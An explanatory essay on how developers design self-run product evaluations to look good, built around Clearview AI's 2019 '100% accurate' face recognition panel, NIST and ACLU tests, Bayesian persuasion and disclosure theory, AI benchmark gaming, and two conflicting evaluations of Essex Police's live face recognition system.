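# How developers design evaluations of their own products to look good

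## One company's "100% accurate" test, taken apart

A self-run evaluation is a test of a product that the product's developer conducts, pays for or controls. Drug companies fund trials of their own drugs, and AI companies publish test results with the models they release. The developer, or someone the developer picked, decides which cases to try, what counts as an error and which results to print. Those decisions can raise a score without improving the product. An October 2019 report on the face recognition company Clearview AI is a useful example because its test is easy to follow and a government agency later tested the company's software.

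Clearview sells police forces a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photo, and the software looks for the same face among images the company has copied from public websites. It returns the pictures that match, with links to the pages they came from. To test the software's accuracy, the company turned to a panel made up of a retired judge, an AI researcher and a writer on cities. In *Accuracy Test Report*, Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn (2019) rated the software "100% accurate" and found its accuracy consistent across all racial and demographic groups. Clearview included the report in a sales pitch to the North Miami police department, and the BuzzFeed News reporters Haskins and Mac later obtained it through a public records request.

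### How the panel ran the test

The panel tested the software on 834 politicians: the 535 members of the US Congress, 119 state legislators from California and 180 from Texas. It submitted a publicly available photo of each one through Clearview's programming interface, which avoided manual entry errors, and the software searched its entire database of 2.8 billion images. The panellists looked at the two top-ranked results for each politician and decided whether they showed that politician. They judged by eye, by reading the web page the picture came from, or both. Some of those pages had disappeared, and in some cases the panel used a cached copy.

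The panel found no wrong matches. The search for one Texas representative brought up arrest photos, but police had arrested that representative, so the panel counted the match as correct.

By the panel's own account, all 834 searches were mated, meaning that the person searched for was in the database. Politicians' faces are all over the public web, and Clearview's database is a copy of a large part of it, so every search had a correct picture to find. The panel planned no non-mated searches, in which the person is not in the database and the right answer is that there is no match. Haskins and Mac also raise the possibility that the database already contained the very photos the panel submitted. Lippman and colleagues describe no step to rule this out, and matching a picture to a copy of itself is much easier than recognising a face.

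### The test it was modelled on

The panel presented its work as a repeat of an earlier, much-publicised test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU had tested Rekognition, Amazon's publicly available face recognition service. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the ACLU loaded 25,000 publicly available arrest photos into Rekognition, left the settings at their defaults, and searched the photos for every sitting member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members to a photo of somebody else. Nearly 40% of these false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

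Lippman and colleagues wrote that they had used "the same basic methodology". They searched for the same members of Congress as the ACLU, but in a different database, so the two tests measured different things. Few if any members of Congress belong in the ACLU's collection of 25,000 mugshots, so nearly all of its searches were non-mated and practically any match was a mistake. Its test therefore measured how often a system returns a false match. Clearview's database always contained the right person, so its panel measured how often a system finds someone it already holds.

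### The error rates, with invented numbers

A search can end in four ways. Suppose that a police force runs 1,000 searches, 400 of them for people who are in the database and 600 for people who are not, with these results:

| | System reports a match | System reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database (400 searches) | 380 true positives | 20 misses |
| Person is not in the database (600 searches) | 30 false positives | 570 correct rejections |

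The true positive rate is the share of real targets that the system catches, here 380 out of 400, or 95%. (Returning the wrong face for somebody who is in the database counts as a miss in the table.) The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags, here 30 out of 600, or 5%. The base rate is the share of real targets among everyone screened, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 380 out of 410, or about 93%. An officer looking at a match mostly cares about precision, which falls as targets become rarer even if the system does not change.

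The same software can produce quite different figures in all four cells, depending on where someone sets the threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match only when the score reaches the threshold. If the police force in the example raised the threshold, it might get 340 true positives and 6 false ones. The false positive rate would drop from 5% to 1% and precision would rise to 98%, but the true positive rate would fall from 95% to 85%.

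The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition, measures the two kinds of error with separate batches of searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that mated searches give the miss rate and non-mated searches give the false positive rate. Clearview's test had only mated searches. Its upper row reads 834 and 0, for a true positive rate of 100%. Its lower row is empty, so its false positive rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If none of the 535 members was among the arrest photos, the ACLU's test had only non-mated searches. Its upper row is then empty, and its lower row reads 28 and 507, for a false positive rate of 5.2%.

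The empty lower row matters a great deal for a tool like this. Software with no threshold, which always returns the two closest faces however poor the likeness, could score 100% on the panel's test if it ranked faces well. It would still produce a false match every time police searched for someone outside the database. The ACLU made this its first objection in *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn't Make Your Face Surveillance Product*. It asked what happens when police search for a person whose photo is not in the database, how often the system then returns a false match, and whether the errors are worse for people of colour.

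### The dispute over the threshold

Amazon also objected to the ACLU's design, saying that Rekognition's default confidence threshold of 80% was fine for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but wrong for identifying people. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that Amazon advises police to use at least 95%, while Matt Wood, a manager at its cloud computing division, wrote in a blog post that they should use 99%. Amazon reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

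Amazon was right that the 28 false matches depended on the setting, and a critic can pick an unflattering setting just as a developer can pick a flattering one. The ACLU could answer that it had tested the product as Amazon supplied it, and that Amazon's own staff disagreed on the threshold police should use. The rerun was a first-party result, reported by Amazon itself. A higher threshold also makes a system miss more of the people it should find, so the absence of false matches doesn't show how well the system works unless the misses are counted too.

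Clearview's panel sided with Amazon. It noted that the ACLU had used a threshold of 80% where Amazon recommended 95%, and added that Clearview fixes its own at 99.6% and does not let users change it. But 99.6% on Clearview's scale could be more or less strict than 80% on Amazon's. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, that each developer chooses its own scale, and that the meaning of a given threshold often changes between versions of an algorithm. Only a measured false positive rate would show which threshold is stricter, and the panel did not measure one.

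### Whether a bigger database made the test harder

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, responded to the critics by telling Haskins and Mac that the company had run the same photos as the ACLU against a database over 100,000 times larger, and had scored 100% despite "that higher level of difficulty".

This argument is partly right. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) observes that larger databases tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike, which makes false matches more likely. But lookalikes do the most harm in non-mated searches, so those are the searches to run on a large database. In a mated search, a lookalike has to outrank the right person. A politician is likely to have many pictures on the public web, and only two of them had to come out on top. The size of the database therefore made the panel's test harder by adding lookalikes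 and easier by adding pictures of the politicians, but Ton-That mentioned only that it made the test harder.

### Clear photos and demographic groups

The ACLU also objected to the photos. Police often work from poor images, and accuracy drops when lighting and picture quality are bad, so choosing official portraits raises the score. NIST's figures for a later Clearview algorithm, submitted in June 2024, indicate the size of the effect. In databases of 1.6 million people, the algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.08% of searches with frontal mugshots. The figure was 4.4% with profile mugshots and 4.9% with photos from immigration kiosks, about sixty times the rate for frontal mugshots.

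Clear photos do less to prevent false positives. NIST, in *FRTE Demographics*, attributes these mainly to anatomical similarity between two people's faces, and they occur in pristine images too. The panel could therefore have learned something about false positives from its politicians' portraits if it had searched a database that did not include those politicians.

This also undercuts the claim of equal accuracy across groups. When every search succeeds, every group scores 100%, and the panel printed no separate counts. The large demographic gaps that NIST reports are in false positives. NIST highlights one algorithm on its leaderboard whose false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women, and another whose rate for every group of women is no more than three times the Eastern European rate. Part of such a gap comes from how many people of each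 group are in the database. A test made up of mated searches cannot distinguish between these two kinds of algorithm. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, also told Haskins and Mac that 834 legislators do not represent the population. She thought the ACLU's method was a poor measure of a commercial product, too. It had exposed weaknesses in one system, which is a smaller task than certifying another. Ton-That disagreed and said the test had covered every demographic group in the general population.

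### The three judges

The report's cover describes the test as independently conducted. Jonathan Lippman had been chief judge of New York State. Nicholas Cassimatis had taught computer science and cognitive science and had led Samsung's AI research in North America. Aaron Renn was a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and had earlier managed software testing as a consultant. Their biographies mention no work on face recognition, and Adam Harvey, a researcher in the field, told Haskins and Mac that none of them appeared to have any.

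Two of the three described how they came to the job. Lippman had known Richard Schwartz, a co-founder of Clearview, since Schwartz's days at the New York *Daily News*, and Schwartz introduced him to the company. Cassimatis met Ton-That through a mutual friend. Both said they had worked unpaid. Renn did not answer the reporters, though Ton-That had previously said he met Schwartz at a Manhattan Institute event.

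Nothing here suggests that the panel misjudged a photo. Deciding whether two pictures show the same senator takes no special training, especially with the web page at hand. Expertise in face recognition would have mattered earlier, to notice that the plan included no non-mated searches. Clearview nevertheless advertised that "an independent panel of experts" had reached the verdict using the ACLU's methodology. After the ACLU complained, Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its website in January 2020 but kept the reference to the experts.

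### What the government's tests found

Clearview could have obtained better evidence at the time. NIST was already running free, public and independent tests, and its evaluation of algorithms submitted in 2018 used more than 30 million photos of 14.4 million people. NIST first published Clearview's results in October 2021, two years after the panel's report.

That first entry was in the one-to-one test, in which software compares two photos and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports that Clearview placed in the top five in every category except mugshots, where it came eleventh. The company called the result "an unmistakable validation". Techdirt's *Clearview Finally Submits AI For Independent Testing* objected that nobody buys Clearview for that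 task, since its customers search for one unknown face among billions. Ton-That told Biometric Update that Clearview took the one-to-one test first because NIST still required a pass in it before entry to the one-to-many test when the company began its submission, and because only the one-to-one test broke results down by race.

The one-to-many results followed in November and were good. Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* reported from NIST's leaderboard that Clearview came second in the visa kiosk category and in the top ten for border photos, visa-border photos and all three kinds of mugshot. Clearview AI put its rate of correct matches at 99.85% for mugshots in a database of 12 million photos. Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021) quoted a *New York Times* passage that placed the company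 among the top ten of nearly 100 vendors but reported a weaker performance in a version of the test that simulates building access control.

The difference between those two versions comes from the threshold. Clearview's best rankings came in what NIST calls investigation mode, which uses no threshold. The software returns its closest candidates whatever their scores, and NIST counts how often the right person fails to come first. NIST considers this suitable for police investigations in which a human reviewer examines the candidates. But it yields no false positive rate, so even the government ranking that Clearview advertised was based on mated searches. For automated uses such as access control, NIST sets a threshold that keeps false positives rare and then counts the misses. The June 2024 algorithm's miss rate on frontal mugshots rose from 0.08% with no threshold to 0.23% when NIST held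 the false positive rate to 0.3%, and its miss rate on profile mugshots rose from 4.4% to 12.9%. The algorithm ranked 66th of 547 on frontal mugshots without a threshold and 84th with one.

The 2021 rankings do not vindicate the 2019 report, since Ton-That said in October 2021 that Clearview was still rolling out the algorithm that NIST had tested. They do show that a company with a very uninformative test can have a strong product. By Clearview's figure, its software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's mugshots. Software with that miss rate would complete 834 such searches without a miss about 29% of the time, so the panel's 100% was compatible with a good but imperfect system. The panel's test also left the rate of false accusations unknown.

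### The choices open to a test's designer

The designer of a test chooses its cases, and Clearview's panel chose portraits of public figures who were bound to be in the database. The designer also chooses which rival product or method to compare the result with. The panel compared its result with the ACLU's result for Rekognition, but never ran the two products on the same task. The ACLU had used a different database, a different kind of search and a setting that Amazon advised police not to use.

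The panel counted only whether the returned photos showed the right person, and the right person was always among the photos searched, so the score left out false alarms on strangers. The company's founders found at least two of the three judges through people they knew.

The last decision is what to publish. Before it had the panel's figure, Clearview told police in Atlanta that its software was 98.6% accurate on MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark of a million faces. The company told Haskins and Mac that neither the university nor any other outside party had verified the number, and it refused to show them the results. The panel's report gave more detail but omitted the submitted photos, the returned matches and any breakdown by group. Harvey concluded that it did not contain enough information to validate the claim.

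## What a good result proves when the developer designed the test

Nothing suggests that the Clearview panel miscounted, yet software that often accuses strangers could have earned the same 100%. The objection applies to any self-run evaluation, and it has three steps:

1. A result is evidence that a product is good only so far as a good product is likelier than a bad one to produce it.
2. The designer of a test can raise the chance that a bad product passes.
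3. When a designer has done so, a pass proves less.

### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose a buyer initially thinks a product is as likely to be good as bad. Good products pass a certain test 95% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time, so a good product is 9.5 times as likely to pass. This number is called the likelihood ratio. After a pass, the buyer multiplies the odds by it, following Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 90% that the product is good.

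If the developer now swaps the hard cases for easy ones, bad products pass 90% of the time and good products pass as often as before. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.06. The developer can still advertise a pass, but it raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the product is good only from 50% to about 51%.

If every product passes a test, a pass shouldn't change a buyer's view of a product's quality, however optimistic the buyer was beforehand. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved that one result is more favourable than another for every starting belief short of certainty if and only if its likelihood ratio is higher. He calls a result neutral if it is equally likely whatever the product's quality, which is true of a pass on a test that every product passes.

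Step 2 covers what designers can do, but many developers may well choose hard tests. A reader who cannot see which test a developer chose has to average over the possibilities. If half of all developers use the strict test and half the lenient one, regardless of how good their products are, then bad products pass 50% of the time overall, and a product that passes has about a 66% chance of being good. If developers with bad products know they are bad and always pick the lenient test, that chance drops back to 51%. The same 51% applies to developers who ran the strict test, unless their report shows how hard the test was.

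### How a truthful developer can still persuade

The problem remains even when the developer reports results honestly and the reader remembers who designed the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

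With no investigation the judge acquits everybody. With an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
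| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

The investigation points to guilt in 60 of the 100 cases, and the defendant is guilty in 30 of those. That just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60. She knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but no other verdict would serve her better on the evidence she has. Still, the investigation hasn't helped her, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without it.

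A finding of innocence is conclusive in this example because the prosecutor gains nothing by clearing a guilty defendant. When the person reporting a result wanted a good one, a bad result deserves more trust than a good result.

A buyer's standard limits how lenient a developer's test can be, just as the judge's standard limits the investigation. Suppose the earlier buyer, who starts at 50%, buys only when he is at least 80% sure the product is good. A good product must then be at least four times as likely to pass as a bad one, so bad products must pass no more than about 24% of the time. A pass on the test that 90% of bad products pass would not persuade him to buy. A developer profits from a test that lenient only if buyers require very little confidence or don't realise how lenient it is.

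Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge knows the design of the investigation and that the prosecutor cannot hide or distort its outcome. They consider this a fair approximation for a soft drink maker's public taste test, and for drug trials because major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. These assumptions fit less well where a developer can run a test in private and describe it in a paragraph.

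The prosecutor's gain also depends on the judge facing a yes-or-no choice. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's second case, a lobbyist funds a study to influence a politician who sets a policy somewhere on a scale. If the politician is rational, her belief after the study, averaged over its possible results, must equal her belief before it. If she also adjusts the policy in proportion to changes in her belief, no study can shift the policy on average. The lobbyist then does best with a fully revealing study or with none, depending on how closely the policy he wants follows the truth. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be unable to commit to reporting results without distortion, or that real interests may differ from those in the example.

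### Whether sceptical readers can force disclosure

Readers can defend themselves by assuming the worst about anything a developer leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". He therefore does best to state the number, whatever it is. Economists call this unravelling. Once sellers with full boxes speak up, buyers expect less from those who stay silent, which gives sellers with progressively emptier boxes a reason to speak too.

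Milgrom proves the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so any other report he chooses must earn him at least as much as full disclosure would. Buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so vague reports can't earn him more than full disclosure on average. Every report must therefore earn him exactly what full disclosure would.

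This argument needs conditions that product tests often fail to meet. If it held for them, a law against lying would make disclosure rules unnecessary, and police forces would have assumed that Clearview's missing false positive rate was the worst possible.

Buyers must be able to check the seller's statements easily. Anyone can weigh a diamond or count the oranges in a box, but Grossman points out that a patient cannot easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Most customers couldn't check a developer's reported error rate either.

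Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. A developer that never measured its false positive rate has nothing to withhold, and one that expects bad news can avoid measuring it. Milgrom assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and admits that this assumption is extreme. A sceptical reader could still ask why a developer skipped a cheap, well-known test, but only if the reader knows which tests exist and what they cost.

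The argument is also weaker when the buyer can take in only a few items. Milgrom finds an equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour) in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, since he assumes that each hidden item is no better than the worst one he saw, but he doesn't learn how good each hidden item is.

Not reporting a good result can even be a sign of strength. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied cases in which the audience has some information of its own. Among those with good news, the weakest have the most reason to share it, so sharing it can make a strong candidate look weak. They tested this idea by checking whether academics use "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi. By the same logic, an established company might not mention that it passed a routine test because doing so would make it look anxious. A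 reader who took the omission to mean that the company had failed would be wrong.

### When selected results still inform the reader

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, found that publishing only the best results can leave a reader better informed than publishing the same number picked at random. A University of Copenhagen summary of the research, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, gives the example of an examiner who can ask questions at random or let the candidate choose her favourites from a larger batch. Whether selection helps the examiner depends on how the results are distributed, and it always helps when they follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

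Suppose a developer runs a noisy test ten times and publishes the highest score. On average, the best of ten normally distributed scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value (the standard deviation measures how widely single scores vary). A reader who takes the score at face value will badly overestimate the product. But the best of ten also varies about 40% less than a single score, so a reader who knows there were ten runs can subtract 1.5 standard deviations and get a better estimate than one honestly reported run would give.

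The result doesn't hold for some kinds of data, such as a pass on a pass-or-fail test. If a good product passes 80% of the time and a bad one 30%, a pass in a single run has a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Given ten tries, the bad product passes at least once 97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for "passed at least once" is 1.03. A reader who knows about the ten tries still can't recover what the single run would have shown.

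*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses an earlier and simpler model to compare three ways a biased researcher might manipulate a drug trial. He can choose which patients enter it, steer particular patients towards the drug or the placebo, or report only the best of several experiments. The evaluator who decides on approval expects the manipulation and allows for it. If she approves only on strong evidence, she is worse off when the researcher picks the patients or the results. She is better off when he steers patients between the two groups, because his knowledge of how they would fare without the drug can remove some of the noise from the comparison. If she rejects only on strongly negative evidence, she is better off when he picks the patients, since a drug that fails even with favourable patients is very probably no good.

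These benefits go to readers who know about the selection and correct for it properly. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tests a model of this kind in the laboratory, with people playing the researcher and the evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, the power to manipulate sometimes hurts the researcher because the evaluator becomes more suspicious, but in the laboratory it always helped.

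### When someone else writes the test

AI developers also report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that outsiders often write. The developer doesn't choose the tasks but can prepare for them. Preparation, like easy tasks, can raise the chance that a bad model scores well. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model this preparation as a game between developers.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, describes in an appendix a game in which each developer decides how much benchmark material to mix into its training data. Adding more raises the model's score relative to the average competitor, but it also reduces the model's general ability somewhat and may lead to exposure. In equilibrium, either no developer does this or all do it to the same degree, depending on the size of the gains and drawbacks. If all do it, none gains on the others,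 because the reward comes from scoring above average, but they all still lose some general ability and risk exposure.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines how much cheating a benchmark can withstand. It treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a task's data amounts to rigging part of an election. It measures robustness as the smallest share of tasks that a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top.

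Benchmark designers can also plan for how developers will respond. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a designer who gives each item a weight and a lab that then decides where to put its effort. The lab's expected scores depend on the weights and on how readily effort improves each item. A heavy weight on an item that is easy to improve but of little use draws effort that would be more useful elsewhere.

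*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who invest in skills such as coding and mathematics to win more head-to-head comparisons. These developers can climb only by building a better product, so the analysis leaves out flattery. But the paper's data suggest why flattery might tempt a developer. On LM Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between them, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. When rivals are that close, a small artificial gain can move a model up several places.

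In all four models, the developers face the same test. A developer writing its own system card, the report it publishes with an AI model, can also choose which tests to run, so it is more like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

### Four histories of one score

A company might report 97% accuracy for its transcription software on 500 recordings, all of clear speech in quiet rooms. It may have committed fraud by inventing some of the transcripts. It may have deliberately designed a flattering test by trying noisy recordings first, seeing the software fail and then putting together a quieter set. Or an engineer who believed in the product may have unconsciously favored it, throwing out noisy recordings one by one because each seemed too poor to be fair, without asking whether any were too clear. The company may also sell only to audiobook publishers, in which case it tested the software honestly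 for its intended use.

All four companies would print the same figure, and it would be false only for the fraudulent one. A reader cannot always detect fraud by studying the design. Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) describe Alexander Hamilton, a military surgeon whose 1816 thesis reported a trial of bloodletting on 366 sick soldiers. Three surgeons took patients in turn, which is a sensible way to get comparable groups. The surgeon who bled his patients lost 35 of them, while the two who never did lost two and four. Hamilton's biographer concluded that he had invented the trial to get his degree.

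Flattering test design can be hard to distinguish from fraud. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Each score could be accurate for the model tested, but readers would be misled if they assumed that all the scores came from a single model.

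If a reader knows the full design and trusts the figures, the developer's motive makes no difference to what a result proves. The likelihood ratio depends on how often good and bad products pass, and the quiet recordings affect those rates in the same way regardless of who chose them or why. The ratio does depend on what the reader wants to use the product for. An audiobook publisher learns a good deal from the 97%, while a court that needs transcripts of bad phone lines learns very little, whether or not the company meant to flatter its product.

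Motive matters when the report leaves gaps. A company that picked quiet recordings to hide a weakness probably made its unreported choices to hide weaknesses too, while one that picked them because it was testing for audiobooks had no such reason. Fraud matters because the reported result may not be the one the test produced. Suppose that 5% of developers with bad products invent a pass on the strict test from the first example. A reported pass then raises the buyer's confidence that the product is good to 87% instead of 90%. In this example, occasional fraud reduces that confidence much less than the lenient test did, which lowered it to 51% even though nobody lied.

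### The case for letting developers test

Testing is expensive, and developers have a reason to pay for it. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite an estimate that drug companies spend over $14 billion a year on clinical trials of their own products. Without that money, many of the trials might not happen, and a careful reader can still learn more from a biased trial than from no trial. Unlike outsiders, developers can also test a product before release, while there is still time to fix it, and examine parts they would never give to a rival or a critic.

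Developers usually know their product best. An engineer who has watched a system fail for two years knows where to look for the next failure and can write a test that a bad version would struggle to pass. The engineer could just as easily use that knowledge to write a lenient test. When a company tests privately to find faults, though, it has no outside audience to impress, and a flattering result would only mislead its own staff.

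A developer with a good product can also gain from a hard test. In the first example, a pass on the strict test was worth 90% and a pass on the lenient one 51%, if buyers could tell the tests apart. Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) find that the power to manipulate can hurt the researcher as well as the evaluator, because the evaluator discounts everything the researcher reports. In those cases, both would gain from strict procedures that remove that power.

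In a text published in 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who treated fevers by bloodletting to test their method against his. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients into two groups by casting lots, and each side would treat one group in its own way. Each side would bet 300 florins, and the number of funerals would decide the winner. Van Helmont was proposing a test of his own method, but casting lots would have kept him from choosing the healthier patients. There is no sign that anyone accepted the challenge.

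## Choosing test cases the product will handle well

Van Helmont's lots would have stopped both sides from picking the patients most likely to live. Most developers face no such restriction when they test their own products. They choose the test set (the cases on which they try the product) and can make it easy. A test set is easy if the product does better on it than it will in the use the developer claims for the product. Quiet recordings, for example, are an easy test set for transcription software if the developer claims it works for courts, but a fair one if the claim is that it works for audiobook publishers.

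A developer can make a test easy by filling it with cases that suit the product, as the Clearview panel did with politicians' portraits. It can exclude hard cases, either beforehand or after seeing how the product did on them. It can use cases from the product's training data. It can also test an easier task that has the same name as the one customers are paying for.

A developer can raise a product's average score by adding easy test cases or dropping hard ones. Suppose transcription software gets 99% of words right in clear recordings and 60% in noisy ones. It scores 80% on a test with equal numbers of each, 95% on a test with nine clear recordings for every noisy one, and 99% if the developer drops the noisy recordings.

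### Two tests of one police system

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a set of photos of people the police want to find. Police in Essex, east of London, have used it regularly since August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The system alerts officers when a match scores at least 55 on Corsight's 100-point scale. Two research teams, commissioned by police and government bodies rather than Corsight, have measured how often the software recognises people on the watchlist at that threshold.

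The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time. In another test, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge found a rate of 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

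The laboratory used video from the summer of 2022, when police in London and Cardiff had 401 actors, extras and police cadets walk past the cameras almost 4,000 times in total during five real deployments. All five days were bright and sunny. The organisers asked the walkers to behave normally but not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. On the same day, a photographer took each walker's picture indoors, face-on and in even light, and retook any that fell short of the police standard for mugshots. The laboratory later ran the video through Corsight's software, which searched for each passing walker among these pictures and about 180,000 police custody photos.

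The Cambridge test took place in February 2025. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras in live use on marked police vans in Chelmsford. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, writes in *Equality impact assessment* (2026) that the researchers designed the test to replicate the conditions of a real deployment.

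| | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Corsight's Apollo 4 | Corsight's software, running on the force's live system |
| Walkers | 401, asked not to look down at phones | 188 actors |
| Cameras | Recorded video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Live cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| Recognised at threshold 55 | 89% | 50.7% |

### Why the two figures differ

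Chance cannot explain a gap this wide. Even if each of the 188 actors had walked past only once, the margin of error on the Cambridge figure would be about seven percentage points either way.

The length of the watchlist doesn't explain it either. The National Physical Laboratory searched about 180,000 photos, while the force's own watchlists average about 2,000. A longer list gives strangers more chances to outrank the right person, so if length made any difference, it should have made the laboratory's test harder. The laboratory also tried stricter thresholds, and at 63 the software still recognised people on 83% of passes.

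The software may have changed between the tests. Jennings records that Corsight altered its algorithm after the Cambridge results, which showed that it recognised Black people more often than white people. If Apollo 4 was newer than the version on the vans in February 2025, the higher figure is partly due to a better product. A new version could also use a different scoring scale, so a threshold of 55 might not be equally strict in both tests.

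Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's public explanation of the results, says both teams found that the environment affected how well the software identified people. Across the laboratory's five sunny days, the recognition rate ranged from 84% on one July day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, with the same software and the same instructions to the walkers. Differences between the groups of walkers may explain some of that range. Winter light, older photos or a badly placed camera could plausibly lower the rate much further.

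Test conditions therefore probably explain most of the gap, but the tests differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed. The Essex Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises the force, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to find out why their results disagreed. A vendor that could choose between these two designs might be able to shift its score by up to 38 points without changing the software or misreporting anything.

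### How an easy test affects other conclusions

The easier test also made the software's accuracy look more equal across racial groups. Cambridge found that it would recognise about ten more Black people than white people in every 100, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory's figures were 91% for Black walkers and 88% for white walkers, which was not a significant difference. When software recognises nearly everyone, there is little room for a gap between groups, and at Clearview's 100% there could be no gap at all.

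The choice of test also affected the advice on the threshold. The Cambridge researchers recommended lowering it so that the software would recognise more people. Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, used the laboratory's results to advise that a drop to 51 would add only 1.7 percentage points to the recognition rate, which might not justify the extra false alarms. The force kept the threshold at 55. The laboratory test left little room for improvement because the software already recognised nine people in ten. If it recognises only half on the streets of Essex, a lower threshold might let it recognise many more.

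### A one-to-one figure for a one-to-many search

Before either study, Essex Police had relied on test results that Corsight supplied. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses 'incoherent' facial recognition assessment* describes an earlier version of the force's equality assessment, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law. The assessment cited a "bias differential" of 0.0006 from NIST's 2022 test of a Corsight algorithm. According to the supplier, this was the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested.

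According to Jennings, this number is based on the false match rate, which is the false positive rate for a single comparison between two photos. With the threshold set to give a false match rate of 0.0010 for white men, the rates were 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. The difference between the highest and lowest rates is 0.0006.

Computer Weekly confirmed with NIST that the metric came from one-to-one matching, which is what a passport gate does. A police camera performs a one-to-many search, comparing each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match.

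Suppose that software has a false match rate of one in a million, which sounds negligible, and that a watchlist holds 10,000 faces. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that someone who is not on the list sets off at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

That is about 1% per passer-by, so in a crowd of 20,000 people who are not on the list, about 200 would set off a false alert.

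Patrick Grother, a scientist at NIST, told Computer Weekly that the chance of a false positive should grow in proportion to the size of the database if a developer builds its search out of separate one-to-one comparisons, but that some developers build it differently. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because some people's faces are more prone to false matches than others. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, three of the 401 walkers caused all seven false alerts at threshold 55. If one passer-by's face resembles several people on a watchlist, that person gets several false matches, and fewer people get one than the formula predicts.

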